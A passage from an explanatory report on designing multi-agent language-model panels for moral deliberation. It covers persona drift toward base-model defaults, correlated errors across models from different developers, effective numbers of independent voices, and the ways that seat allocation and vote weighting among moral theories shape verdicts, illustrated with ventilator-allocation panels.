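Here *m* is the group's average position, from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), *h* is the built-in leaning, *J* is the strength of the other agents' influence, and *β* rises as the temperature falls. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. If an evenly divided group has *J* = 1 and a slight leaning of *h* = 0.1, about 93% are in favour after three rounds when there is little randomness (*β* = 2), but only 54% are when there is a lot (*β* = 0.5). The equation describes large groups, and the change is less abrupt in a panel of six. Okawa's tasks were not moral ones, but the mechanism requires only a leaning and some conformity.

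### Why a debate can tilt even if nobody moves

A designer might prevent drift by forbidding the agents to concede. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) forbade concessions in debates on 145 questions, most of them moral. They first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their own answers, and kept only the questions on which each model gave the same answer when the wording changed. These stable answers are what the paper calls beliefs. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. In the main comparison, every model argued both sides of each question, and the judge read the arguments in both orders, which gave 24 judgments per question.

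All four models won more often when they defended the position they had given as their own. Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, one for arguing for its own stance and one for arguing against it. The first was higher for all four. Models that argued alone before a judge who questioned them had the same advantage.

A Kantian persona and a utilitarian persona could therefore both stay in character throughout the deliberation, and the one closer to the base model's default values would still be more likely to win. The transcript would show no drift in either persona.

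It is less certain that models argue better for what they believe. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own stance, without knowing which was which, and rated those against the stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its judgments, regardless of which debater argued for it. Haiku may have shared the debaters' defaults. Some questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also have a side that is easier to defend. Having each model argue both sides makes the contest fair between models but not between positions. Under either explanation, positions near the default start with an advantage when debaters and voters run on one base model.

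### Asking the model without a persona

To find the base model's default answer, a designer can ask it the panel's question several times without a persona, keeping the options, answer format and temperature the same as in the panel. Carro and colleagues asked each question five times, took the most frequent answer, and then checked it against a paraphrase. More than half of their 300 original questions failed this check for at least one of the four models, so a model often has no stable default.

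Suppose the base model, answering without a persona, chooses a lottery for ventilators in 85 of 100 answers. If a panel moves from three votes for the lottery to five, drift toward the model's default is an obvious possible cause. If the base model chose the lottery in only 15 of 100 answers, the same shift would go against its default, and the personas or their arguments would be a likelier cause.

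Another approach is to include an agent without a profile in the debate. *ExpertIVS* (2026) places one alongside eight agents modelled on survey respondents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This shows how the model's default position develops during a debate. But the extra agent's speeches may influence the others, so measuring the default position separately is cleaner.

Samway and colleagues found that models saved the larger group more consistently when they reasoned before deciding. On a scale where 1 means always, the average score was 0.79 when models reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first and explained afterwards. If the personas reason before voting, the default measurement should have the model reason before deciding too.

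A model given no persona also answers as a character, its normal assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 characters. The assistant lay at one extreme of the main dimension along which the characters differed, near consultants and analysts and far from ghosts and bards. An instruction such as "You are an American" may produce a different stance from the assistant's, so a careful designer would try asking with and without one.

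### Holding the default back

The most common remedy is a richer persona. Bandaru and colleagues expanded one-line descriptions into biographies of about 100 words, with core beliefs and trusted news sources. In interviews, the share of Republican personas' answers that matched the assigned outlook ranged from 84.5% to 100% across models and persona genders with the short descriptions, and from 89.3% to 100% with the biographies. Yet Republican personas with high interview scores still changed their positions in debate. Results from Atif and colleagues suggest that a biography can even make it harder for a persona to express its assigned values, and that stating those values directly works better. They also found that instructions to speak persuasively were the strongest predictor of a persona misrepresenting its values, multiplying the odds by three to five. Telling personas to win a debate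 may therefore make them represent their assigned views less faithfully.

Personas have considerable influence, and the base model's default values can affect a persona without overriding it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) of moral debates on 131 scenarios, in which political ideology and personality were the persona traits that most affected stances and outcomes.

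Restating an agent's commitment takes fewer resources and kept nearly every agent from changing position in the Korean debates, but it also removes much of the reason for holding a debate.

A more thorough solution is to train a separate version of the model for each seat. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical versions, and tests how often each agrees with statements typical of its own theory. Such training can reduce the model's general ability. As Taubenfeld and colleagues pushed Mistral further towards Republican views, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59.0% to as low as 48.6%. Their preference-training method moved the model's views the furthest, but the score was still 57.0%.

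Designers can also steer a model while it runs by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Lu and colleagues found that steering away from the assistant character made models adopt other roles more fully, although steering too strongly made them mystical or theatrical. The researchers tested this with questions such as "Who are you?", so a model could pass and still make the assistant's moral judgments while speaking as a Kantian.

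How well steering or prompting works also depends on the model's training history. Liu and colleagues tested this on party politics with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared versions that two stages of training had left neutral with versions that both stages had pushed towards Republican answers. A prompt designed to override the model's preference changed 58% of answers in the neutral versions and 2% in the Republican-leaning ones. Steering changed 30% and 6% respectively. The hardest personas to create are probably those that oppose a default that every stage of training reinforced.

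### Telling drift from persuasion

Some movement towards the default may be justified, because training exposes a model to a vast amount of moral and factual argument, and its default may reflect the better case. A persona that comes to accept climate science during a debate has arguably learned something. Taubenfeld and colleagues answer that the agents also drifted on matters of opinion, and that their retrained Mistral led agents to treat climate change as less serious. The ratings in that experiment followed the model even when it contradicted the evidence.

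A designer can separate the effect of the arguments from that of the base model's default by varying each independently. A persona that follows the stronger case both towards and away from the default is responding to the arguments. To vary the default, the designer can run the same persona with a fixed transcript on two base models with opposite defaults. Suppose the persona starts at 5 on both models, whose defaults are 8 and 2. If it ends at 6.5 on both, the arguments explain the change. If it ends at 6.5 on the first and 3.5 on the second, the defaults explain it. If it ends at 6.5 and 5.5, a reasonable estimate is that the arguments moved it up by 1 point and each default pulled it half a point towards itself.

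A fixed transcript shows only how the default affects a persona's response to arguments. The default may also affect how well the base model writes each side's case. To test this, the designer can have each of the two base models write speeches for the same personas, then have one unchanged set of agents vote after reading each version. If the votes differ between versions by more than they do between repeated runs of the same version, the choice of model has changed the outcome through the speeches alone.

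## Does mixing different base models give independent moral voices?

If one model's defaults can influence every persona, an obvious remedy is to assign the personas to models from different developers. Each developer trains on its own example answers and preference data, so the models may favor different answers to a moral question. On a mixed panel, those tendencies could partly cancel out, and no single model's defaults would determine the verdict.

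Mixing base models gives independent moral voices only if the models' default positions differ. Developers train on much of the same public text, and their models can take the same positions. In Jang and colleagues' simulated poll on nuclear reactors, for example, models from four developers all favoured halting construction, so a panel that mixed them would probably have done the same.

### How many voices do six seats provide?

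Suppose each of *n* seats rates a proposal on a numerical scale, and the seat's base model shifts the rating up or down by an amount that varies from question to question. Call this shift the leaning, and let *σ*² be its variance, a measure of its spread across questions. If the seats' leanings are independent, the leaning in the average rating has variance *σ*²/*n*, so a larger panel cancels more of it.

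If the leanings are correlated, they cancel less well. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of size *σ*², one for each seat, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs (counting each pair in both orders), with an average size of *rσ*². Here *r* is the average correlation between two seats, which is 0 for unrelated leanings and 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

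(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

A panel of *k* independent seats would have a variance of *σ*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Six seats with *r* = 0.6 count as 6/4 = 1.5 independent voices. Adding seats hardly helps, because even a hundred would count as only 1.66. Reducing the correlation helps more, and at *r* = 0.2 the same six seats count as three.

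Suppose, as an invented example, that two seats have a correlation of 0.9 if they use the same model and 0.5 if they use different models. Six seats on one model then count as 1.1 independent voices. With three models in two seats each, the average correlation is 0.58 and the panel counts as 1.5 voices. Six different models count as 1.7, which is an improvement but still far from six independent voices.

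To estimate *r*, a designer has to correct the percentage of questions on which two models agree for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that each choose a lottery in 80% of cases will agree 68% of the time by chance. If two models with that same rate agree 90% of the time, the correlation is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The models should also answer without personas, because a deontologist and a consequentialist may disagree even when one model writes both. The formula can still make a panel look more independent than it is, because correlation only measures how the models' leanings vary together and misses any leaning that all the models share equally on every question.

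Another way to count voices is to compare the texts themselves. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Vendi score, which is 1 when all texts in a set are alike and equals the number of texts when all are entirely different. Qwen3-8B wrote 15 argumentative essays per prompt with each method. The essays scored 1.52 when the model wrote directly, 1.47 after debates among identical agents, and 1.67 after debates among agents with different personas. The researchers raised the score to 2.24 by giving each agent a fixed style of thinking and showing it only the responses least like its own. These results suggest that a single model may supply little variety, even with personas. But the score measures similarity of meaning, so two essays with opposite verdicts could still count as similar.

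### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence comes from factual tests, where researchers can look at wrong answers alone. Two models may agree on a right answer because it is right, but agreement on a wrong answer needs another explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two public collections of test results, HELM and Hugging Face. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice would have given about 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a designer who picks the best model from each developer may get less independence than expected. These percentages describe shared errors and can't be used as *r* in the formula.

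*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how such overlap limits a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were independent and each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. Weak models can also lower the majority's accuracy, but voting can't correct errors that the models share.

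Models with unrelated training can make similar errors because a badly worded question or an attractive wrong option can mislead them all, just as it can mislead people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the number of errors each pair of models shares with the number expected from how often other models choose the same wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) makes a related correction for GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong, and models from the two developers gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. With so few questions, however, the overlap could be due to chance.

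When a panel's models make the same mistake, their votes don't correct each other, whatever the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, so using models from other developers may help if the models learned the same bias, but a misleading question needs to be rewritten.

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers to check models against, so if five models all prefer allocating ventilators by lottery, a designer can measure the agreement but can't tell how much of it comes from shared bias.

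### What happens when different models debate

Experiments with mixed teams also use mostly factual questions. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) formed teams of three from a pool of small models and tested them with three debate methods, on text questions and on questions with images. They compared each mixed team with the worst and best same-model teams. In the standard form of debate on text questions, the worst same-model team scored 63.6%, while the best same-model team and the mixed team both scored 72.9%. Across the six combinations of method and question type, the mixed team beat the best same-model team once, tied once and fell short four times. It always beat the worst one by a wide margin. Mixing may therefore be a useful safeguard for a designer who doesn't know which model is best.

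*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found larger losses. Its mixed teams had ten agents, five from each of two models, and worked on difficult mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of the better of its two models. The agents debated in only four of the comparisons and reconsidered alone in the others. The mixed team did worse in three of the four with debate. For example, Qwen and Llama together solved 33.7% of the mathematics problems, while Qwen debating with copies of itself solved 58.8%.

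The exception was Llama and Ministral together, which solved 62.0% of the same problems, compared with 39.3% for debates among Llama agents and 20.7% for debates among Ministral agents. Ministral agents often abandoned correct answers after reading one another's responses, and the Llama agents may have prevented some of that. But the same pair did worse than Ministral alone on the multiple-choice questions, and each result comes from a single run on 100 questions.

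The mixed teams also conformed about as much as the uniform ones. By the end of the debate, between 65 and 85% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their colleagues. On the multiple-choice questions, correct minority answers were lost as agents conformed. At least one agent in the Llama–Ministral team had the right answer to 73.5% of questions before the debate, but to only 65.5% after it. When the agents reconsidered alone instead, this share rose to 85.0%.

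*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for mixing base models. The researchers added personas and different models separately. Their personas were styles of reasoning, such as a rigorous formalist, rather than moral views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in standard debates.

| Team | Science questions, small models | Hard arithmetic, small models | Competition mathematics, large models | Science questions, large models |
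|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 40.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 74.0 |
| One model, different personas | 40.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Different models, no personas | 57.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Different models and personas | 62.0 | 66.3 | 90.0 | 83.0 |

Mixing models raised the scores far more than adding personas did, but the only same-model teams used Qwen3-8B or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large mixed team added GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to Claude, and no team used only GPT-5.4 for comparison. The mixed team may have done better because its members had different strengths, or just because one of them was better at mathematics.

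Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, addressed this problem by comparing each mixed team with a vote among its own members. They used 80 teams of three small models, with no two from the same model family. Each team debated for three rounds. For the vote, the same three models gave nine independent answers and the majority decided. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Accuracy depended mainly on the members' ability, falling from 93.7% for teams of three strong models to 75.6% for teams of three weak ones. Once the researchers controlled for ability, teams gained nothing from including more model families.

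The models did differ, though. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more, and voting without debate usually produced an even larger gain. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. A different model may raise an objection that copies of the first would miss, although a more able teammate could have the same effect.

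### What accuracy implies for moral variety

All these experiments measure whether a team finds the right answer. A moral panel has no best member to compare it with, and its designer may want to mix models to bring several defensible positions into the discussion. A mixed team could do this even if mixing didn't improve its accuracy. Three models may agree on nearly every chemistry question but disagree about assisted dying, or have very different chemistry scores but share one moral outlook.

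The findings about how teams behave are more likely to carry over. If models from different developers adopt one another's answers as readily as copies of one model do, their moral variety is probably greatest before they read each other's answers. Debate may also remove unpopular moral positions, just as it removed correct minority answers. A designer can check for this by collecting each model's answer before the discussion and comparing those answers with the final ones.

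It is also better to choose models by their measured defaults than by who developed them. Suppose three models are each asked 100 times without a persona, and they choose the ventilator lottery 85, 80 and 78 times. Mixing them adds little variety on this question. Models that choose it 85, 45 and 15 times would add more. But selecting models this way also lets the designer influence the verdict by deciding whether most of the panel favours the lottery or opposes it.

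### Separating the model from the moral view

When each persona has its own model and the deontologist loses the debate, the cause may be deontology or the model that wrote the deontologist's speeches. Researchers call this a confound because the two possible causes always occur together.

In both of the mixed debates on gun violence that Bandaru and colleagues chart, GPT-4o-mini wrote the Democrat's speeches and Llama 3.2 wrote the Republican's, so a difference between the two partisans could come from their assigned politics or from their models. The researchers changed the neutral agent's model, using GPT in one debate and Llama in the other. The neutral agent did not side with the partisan that shared its model, and the researchers report the same for other arrangements. This is reassuring for panels in which some agents must share a model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the partisans'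 politics from the effect of their models.

A designer can rotate the models across the personas. In the invented results below, a deontologist and a consequentialist debate twice, swapping models after the first debate. Each number measures how far a persona moves towards the other on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Persona | First debate | Second debate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | 2.0 (model A) | 1.2 (model B) | 1.6 |
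| Consequentialist | 0.5 (model B) | 1.3 (model A) | 0.9 |

Averaged over both models, the deontologist concedes 0.7 points more than its opponent. The first debate alone makes the difference look like 1.5 points. The extra 0.8 comes from the models, since personas written by model A concede 1.65 points on average and those written by model B concede 0.85.

This calculation assumes that each model affects both personas equally. If model A is unusually bad at writing deontologists, the averages won't show it, so the designer should report the individual results as well. If personas written by model A concede more, the reason may be that A gives way easily or that model B, which always writes their opponents, argues well. Two more debates, one with model A writing both personas and one with model B writing both, would distinguish these explanations.

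The number of ways to assign models to seats grows quickly with panel size, reaching 729 for six seats and three models. A designer can have every model occupy every seat once with only three arrangements, by shifting the models along one seat each time. Each arrangement needs repeated runs, so 20 runs apiece would mean 60 debates. Even a verdict that stays the same in every rotation could reflect a default that all three models share, because rotation changes only which model argues for which view.

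### Stubborn models and able models

Some models change their answers much less readily than others, which gives them an advantage in a mixed panel. Suppose a supporter of a proposal starts at 8 and an opponent at 2. In each round, the supporter's model closes 10% of the gap between them and the opponent's model closes 30%. They converge on 6.5, in favour of the proposal. If the designer swaps the models, they converge on 3.5, against it. The moral views, starting positions and arguments can be identical in both cases. With two copies of one model, both agents would move equally and converge on 5. Rotating the models between the roles reveals this effect, whereas a single mixed debate would make the less flexible model's side look more convincing.

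Differences in ability can mislead in the same way. A more capable model may find better objections and write clearer replies, which makes its assigned moral view look stronger. Assigning personas may widen this gap. Ferreira and colleagues found that giving small models any persona reduced their accuracy, and that the loss was smaller for more capable models. If this also applies to moral reasoning, a weaker model will argue its assigned view less well both because it is less capable and because playing a role impairs it more.

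A moral view can also lose its vote for technical reasons. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited answers to 350 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, 82% of the Ministral agents' answers in the last round of debate were unusable because they were cut off before stating a choice, compared with 12% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed Ministral's problem. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar failure when long transcripts filled the space available to a model. In some seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of final answers were empty. On a mixed moral panel, such a limit could remove the vote of the only persona that runs on the affected model, and the result would look like a defeat for that persona's moral view. Designers should therefore check how many answers from each model were blank or unreadable before counting the votes.

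## How does the choice of moral views on the panel change the verdict?

After balancing the base models, a designer still has to decide which moral views the agents will represent. Each agent can change the verdict by persuading others to vote differently (an argument effect) and by casting its own vote (a vote effect). These effects can work against each other. For example, a legal adviser who votes for a lottery adds one vote to it, but if the adviser's warnings about lawsuits turn two other agents against the lottery, it ends up with fewer votes than it would have had without the adviser.

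### Two ventilator panels

Zohny changed the membership of the ADEPT ventilator panel while keeping everything else fixed. The agents chose among four rules:

- *Reallocation* gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassesses them every 48 hours, and lets doctors withdraw a ventilator from a patient whose outlook has worsened.
- *Weighted lottery* also ranks patients by prognosis, but breaks ties with a lottery that slightly favours NHS staff and people from deprived areas.
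- *No withdrawal* allocates each ventilator once, by prognosis, and leaves it in place unless treatment becomes futile.
- *Essential workers* works like reallocation, with extra points for people in essential jobs.

The two panels shared four personas. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the second included a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser instead.

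| Persona | Vote on first panel | Vote on second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Weighted lottery | Weighted lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Weighted lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Weighted lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Weighted lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Weighted lottery | (not on panel) |
| Care ethicist | Weighted lottery | (not on panel) |
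| Deontologist | (not on panel) | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | (not on panel) | Weighted lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two on both panels, but with different sets of supporters. If the four continuing personas had voted on the second panel as they did on the first, the lottery would have had three votes, reallocation two and the no-withdrawal option one. The replacements' own ballots therefore left the lottery with one vote fewer. The continuing personas made up the difference, because the nurse and the consequentialist switched to the lottery and the virtue ethicist switched away from it. According to the paper's abstract, four continuing personas changed their final positions, but its vote tables show only these three changes.

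In a blog post, *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny credits the legal adviser with the nurse's switch. The adviser had argued that reallocation risked breaking UK law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The consequentialist changed sides after taking into account the harms of lawsuits, lost public trust and distress among staff who withdraw ventilators. These explanations fit the personas well. The wording of the lottery rule may also have contributed to the switches. It doesn't mention withdrawal, so an agent that opposed withdrawal could read the rule as excluding it.

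Chance might also explain some of the changes, because each panel ran only once. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few. If each continuing persona independently had a 20% chance of voting differently in two runs of the *same* panel, at least three of the four would do so in about 3% of pairs of runs, compared with 31% if the chance were 50%. One run of each panel isn't enough to estimate the actual chance.

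A smaller effect takes more runs to detect. Suppose the nurse votes for the lottery in 30% of runs of the first panel and 70% of runs of the second. A designer would need about 24 runs of each panel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% with the same probability would take about 93 runs of each.

Even that many runs would not show which new member changed the nurse's vote, since Zohny replaced two at once. To find out, the designer could add two more panels, one with only the deontologist as a new member and one with only the legal adviser. The designer could also separate the effect of the adviser's vote from the effect of the adviser's arguments. ADEPT's ballot is secret and comes last, so the adviser's vote can't influence the other agents, and a recount without it shows how the vote affected the verdict. To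 measure the effect of the arguments, the designer would rerun the debate with the adviser's speeches hidden from the other agents.

### Seats that change little

Adding a moral view to the panel may not change the outcome. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 simulated assemblies that drafted constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the personas, among them a libertarian, a communitarian and a pragmatist. Half the sessions also included an adversary called the Hegemon. The Hegemon made no detectable difference to the mix of themes in the 627 clauses the assemblies wrote.

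The Hegemon's vote was unlikely to matter, because under majority rule it could not defeat a provision that the other five agents supported. Its arguments could still have persuaded them. How strongly it opposed the others depended on the base model. With Z-AI it opposed 94% of provisions, but with Mistral and Elephant Alpha it supported every one, and its proposals were already cooperative before the debate began. Including an adversary on the panel therefore does not guarantee opposition. The comparison of themes is fairly coarse, though, and could miss a change that weakened a provision without altering its subject. The Hegemon did supply 7% of the clauses whose source the researchers could trace, despite attending only half the sessions.

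A lone dissenter also seems unlikely to prevail in other settings. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulates the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually wins over the other eleven, and describes current multi-agent systems as lacking this kind of persuasion of a majority by a minority. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examines committees of two or three models discussing questions of opinion, where members switched options in only 4 to 5% of turns. Still, an agent with a 5% chance of switching in each turn has about a 23% chance of switching at least once in five turns. In one of the paper's examples, one member raised a consideration that another had missed, which is rare among agents with the same prompt and knowledge.

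This suggests that a new seat is most likely to have an argument effect when its persona raises something the others would have overlooked, as the legal adviser did with human-rights law. A persona's traits can matter as well as its reasons. In the moral debates of *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), liberal and open-minded personas persuaded their opponents more often than other personas did. They may have argued better, or their positions may have been closer to the base model's default. A designer who gives the Kantian an open-minded personality and the utilitarian a rigid one could therefore favour Kantian ethics by accident.

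### How many seats is one moral view worth?

Suppose a panel of five votes three to two for option B over option A, and the consequentialist is one of the two agents voting for A. The designer then decides that consequentialism is too varied for one seat and replaces the consequentialist with an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its results, a rule utilitarian, who follows the rules that would have the best results, and a preference utilitarian, who tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible. If all three vote for A, A wins four to three, even though no agent has changed sides or raised a new objection.

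The extra seats can also influence the other agents during the debate. The utilitarians now give three of the seven speeches in each round, whereas the consequentialist gave one of five, and agents that tend to conform may respond to how often a position appears.

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with duplicate options. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that removing one clone should not change the result, except that the other may win in its place. A voting rule that meets this condition is independent of clones. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, does not meet it. If Zohny's second panel had faced two nearly identical lotteries, the lottery's four supporters might have split evenly between them, leaving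 a three-way tie with no withdrawal.

Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular option and passes its ballots to each voter's next choice, meets the condition. A lottery would still win whichever of the three tied options it eliminated first. But Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of the well-known clone-independent rules meets the condition in general once even a small share of voters don't rank the clones next to each other.

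None of this helps with the three utilitarians, because they are duplicate voters and an instant runoff would count all their ballots. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, discusses a standard requirement called the Twin Condition: if a voter joins who has the same preferences as an existing voter, the result must not become worse according to those preferences. This is plainly fair in ordinary elections, where every ballot should count because each newcomer is another person with a claim to be heard. But the designer's utilitarians might be three moral views, or one view described three times.

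If they are one view, the designer can make them share its weight. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop such weights to stop floods of near-identical posts from dominating online feeds. In their simplest rule, every group of duplicates has the same total weight, so each member's weight is

1 / (number of groups × members in its group)

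The panel has five groups, so each of the three utilitarians gets a weight of 1/15 and each of the other four agents gets 1/5. Option A then has 3/15 + 1/5 = 2/5 of the weight, and B wins again with 3/5.

Someone still has to decide that the utilitarians form a group. Berriaud and colleagues treat similarity as a matter of degree and average the weights over a range of thresholds for what counts as a duplicate. Suppose the three utilitarians count as separate views at a share *s* of the thresholds and as one view at the rest, while the other agents always count separately. The weight of option A is

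*s* × 4/7 + (1 − *s*) × 2/5

This exceeds one half when *s* is greater than 7/12, or about 58%. The verdict therefore depends on how the designer measures the distance between moral views. Berriaud and colleagues do not specify a measure and say only that those who use it should choose it transparently and by agreement.

### Why no way of counting is neutral

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a test by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, which treats two theories as the same only if the person deciding is certain never to face a situation in which the theories prescribe different things. Act and rule utilitarianism would count as different, so each would get a seat. But so would countless forms of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, because each form can weight those benefits slightly differently. A moral view could gain seats just because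 its supporters had worked out its details.

Grouping the agents by how they vote on the case at hand has the opposite problem. It would merge the three utilitarians into one voter, but it would also merge the deontologist and the virtue ethicist on Zohny's second panel, who both voted for no withdrawal. Every option with any support would then get exactly one vote.

The designer could group agents by their reasons instead. An act utilitarian may support reallocation because it saves more lives this week, while a rule utilitarian may support it because hospitals that follow such a rule save more lives over the years. The designer could count these as two reasons, or describe both more broadly as saving more lives and count them as one.

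Published lists of moral theories don't settle which views belong on the panel, because they divide the theories differently. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) uses three broad theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics) with 15 subcategories. *MET* (2026) uses eight theories, including care ethics, rights-based ethics and contractarianism, which asks what everyone affected could accept under fair conditions. If each theory got one seat, utilitarians and other consequentialists would hold a third of a panel based on the three broad theories, while utilitarians would hold an eighth of a panel based on the eight. The list of eight also includes pragmatic ethics, though, which is concerned with practical consequences. Neither paper proposes using its list to allot seats, but a designer looking for a standard set of views could easily adopt one.

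Giving consequentialism only one seat is also a choice. Zohny's consequentialist is instructed to prefer act utilitarianism, so neither panel included a rule utilitarian, who might have argued that withdrawal would destroy patients' trust.

### Four ways to allot seats

Giving each family of theories equal seats is the easiest allocation to explain. The designer doesn't have to rank the theories, and each is represented even if few people hold it. The main objection is that equality between families depends entirely on where the designer draws the boundaries between them. Equal seats also give a theory that almost everyone finds implausible the same power as one with strong arguments for it.

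Seats can instead follow credence, the degree of confidence a person has in a theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an example with 40% of the delegates for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics. Splitting a theory into several versions does not reduce its total share of delegates. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism sends 90 delegates out of 100, whether they belong to one party or to ten parties of nine. By contrast, a person who followed only the most credible theory would have to follow egoism, with 10% credence, if utilitarianism were split into ten versions with 9% each.

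Credence also limits the influence of theories that treat every choice as a catastrophe. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the underlying principle Proportional Say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns to outcomes.

The main objection is that a panel has no credences of its own. Newberry and Ord designed their parliament for one person's decision, but a hospital's staff and patients disagree about ethics, so the designer must decide whose confidence counts. That confidence may also vary with the case. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes adjusting credences to the situation and notes that, because they must sum to 1, lowering one theory's share may mean raising another's. Rounding can also distort the shares on a small panel. If utilitarians have a 40% share of six seats and two other theories have 30%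 each, the shares come to 2.4, 1.8 and 1.8 seats, which round to two each, and the utilitarians lose their lead.

Popularity is easier to measure. A survey of philosophers draws on people who have studied the arguments, while a survey of the public gives a panel on public policy some democratic support. Others can check the numbers in both cases. But a count of supporters doesn't show which view is right, and philosophers' opinions partly reflect who enters the profession and what it teaches. Most members of the public don't think of themselves as Kantians or contractarians, so the designer would have to infer their theories from their answers about particular cases. Allocating seats by popularity also leaves out small minorities, because a view held by 5% of people would get only 0.3 of a seat on a panel of six.

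The remaining option is to give seats to the people the decision affects, such as patients, relatives and nurses. They may know about harms that no theorist would think of, and it seems wrong to settle who gets a ventilator without considering the people who might lose one. But the designer must decide how much each interest counts. If the designer allots seats by group size, a small group facing death can lose to a large group facing inconvenience. Allotting them by what each group stands to lose requires the designer to judge how serious each loss is, which is much of what the panel was supposed to deliberate about. People with the same interest may also hold different moral views, as when two disabled patients face the same risk but disagree about whether a lottery is fair.

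Zohny's panels mix these principles, including a nurse and a disability-rights advocate alongside a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist. This brings in both practical knowledge and moral theory, but it makes the 4–2 result hard to interpret because the nurse's vote might represent a profession, its patients or an ethical outlook.

A designer could also use different principles to decide which views may speak and which may vote, for example by letting a wide range speak and giving votes to fewer of them. The designer would then not need to exclude a minority view to keep it from having too much power. But speakers without votes could affect the verdict only by persuading others, and the evidence on lone dissenters suggests that they would often fail.

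### Views and interests without a seat

The usual lists of theories come mostly from European and American philosophy. A panel might have separate seats for Kantian, utilitarian and virtue ethics but none for Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic or Ubuntu ethics (Ubuntu is a southern African tradition that understands a person through relationships with others). Adding one "non-Western" seat would count traditions that disagree with one another as a single view. Translating the prompt doesn't add the missing traditions either. MET's designers translate their eight-theory prompt into other languages to collect moral reasons from them, but the translated prompt still sorts those reasons into the same eight categories.

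Adding a moral tradition to the panel may not be enough to represent it. If the base model's training data covers the tradition mainly through short summaries in English, the persona may repeat a few familiar phrases and otherwise argue from the model's default values. Zohny suggests a form of peer review to check whether personas represent their views properly. If the designer doesn't know a tradition well, the reviewers would need to include people who hold it.

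Other omissions happen because nobody thinks of the group. Zohny warns that without an indigenous health advocate, for example, some injustices may never come up. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require a roster to include at least the prominent conflicting voices. This is a sensible minimum, but it could leave out groups that lack prominence because others have ignored them.

Some of those affected by a decision cannot argue for their own interests. In the ventilator case, a patient who will fall ill next week benefits from a rule that lets doctors withdraw a ventilator from someone who is no longer improving, but that patient cannot yet push for it. Future generations and animals are in a similar position. The designer can appoint a spokesperson for them or rely on a moral theory that already counts their interests.

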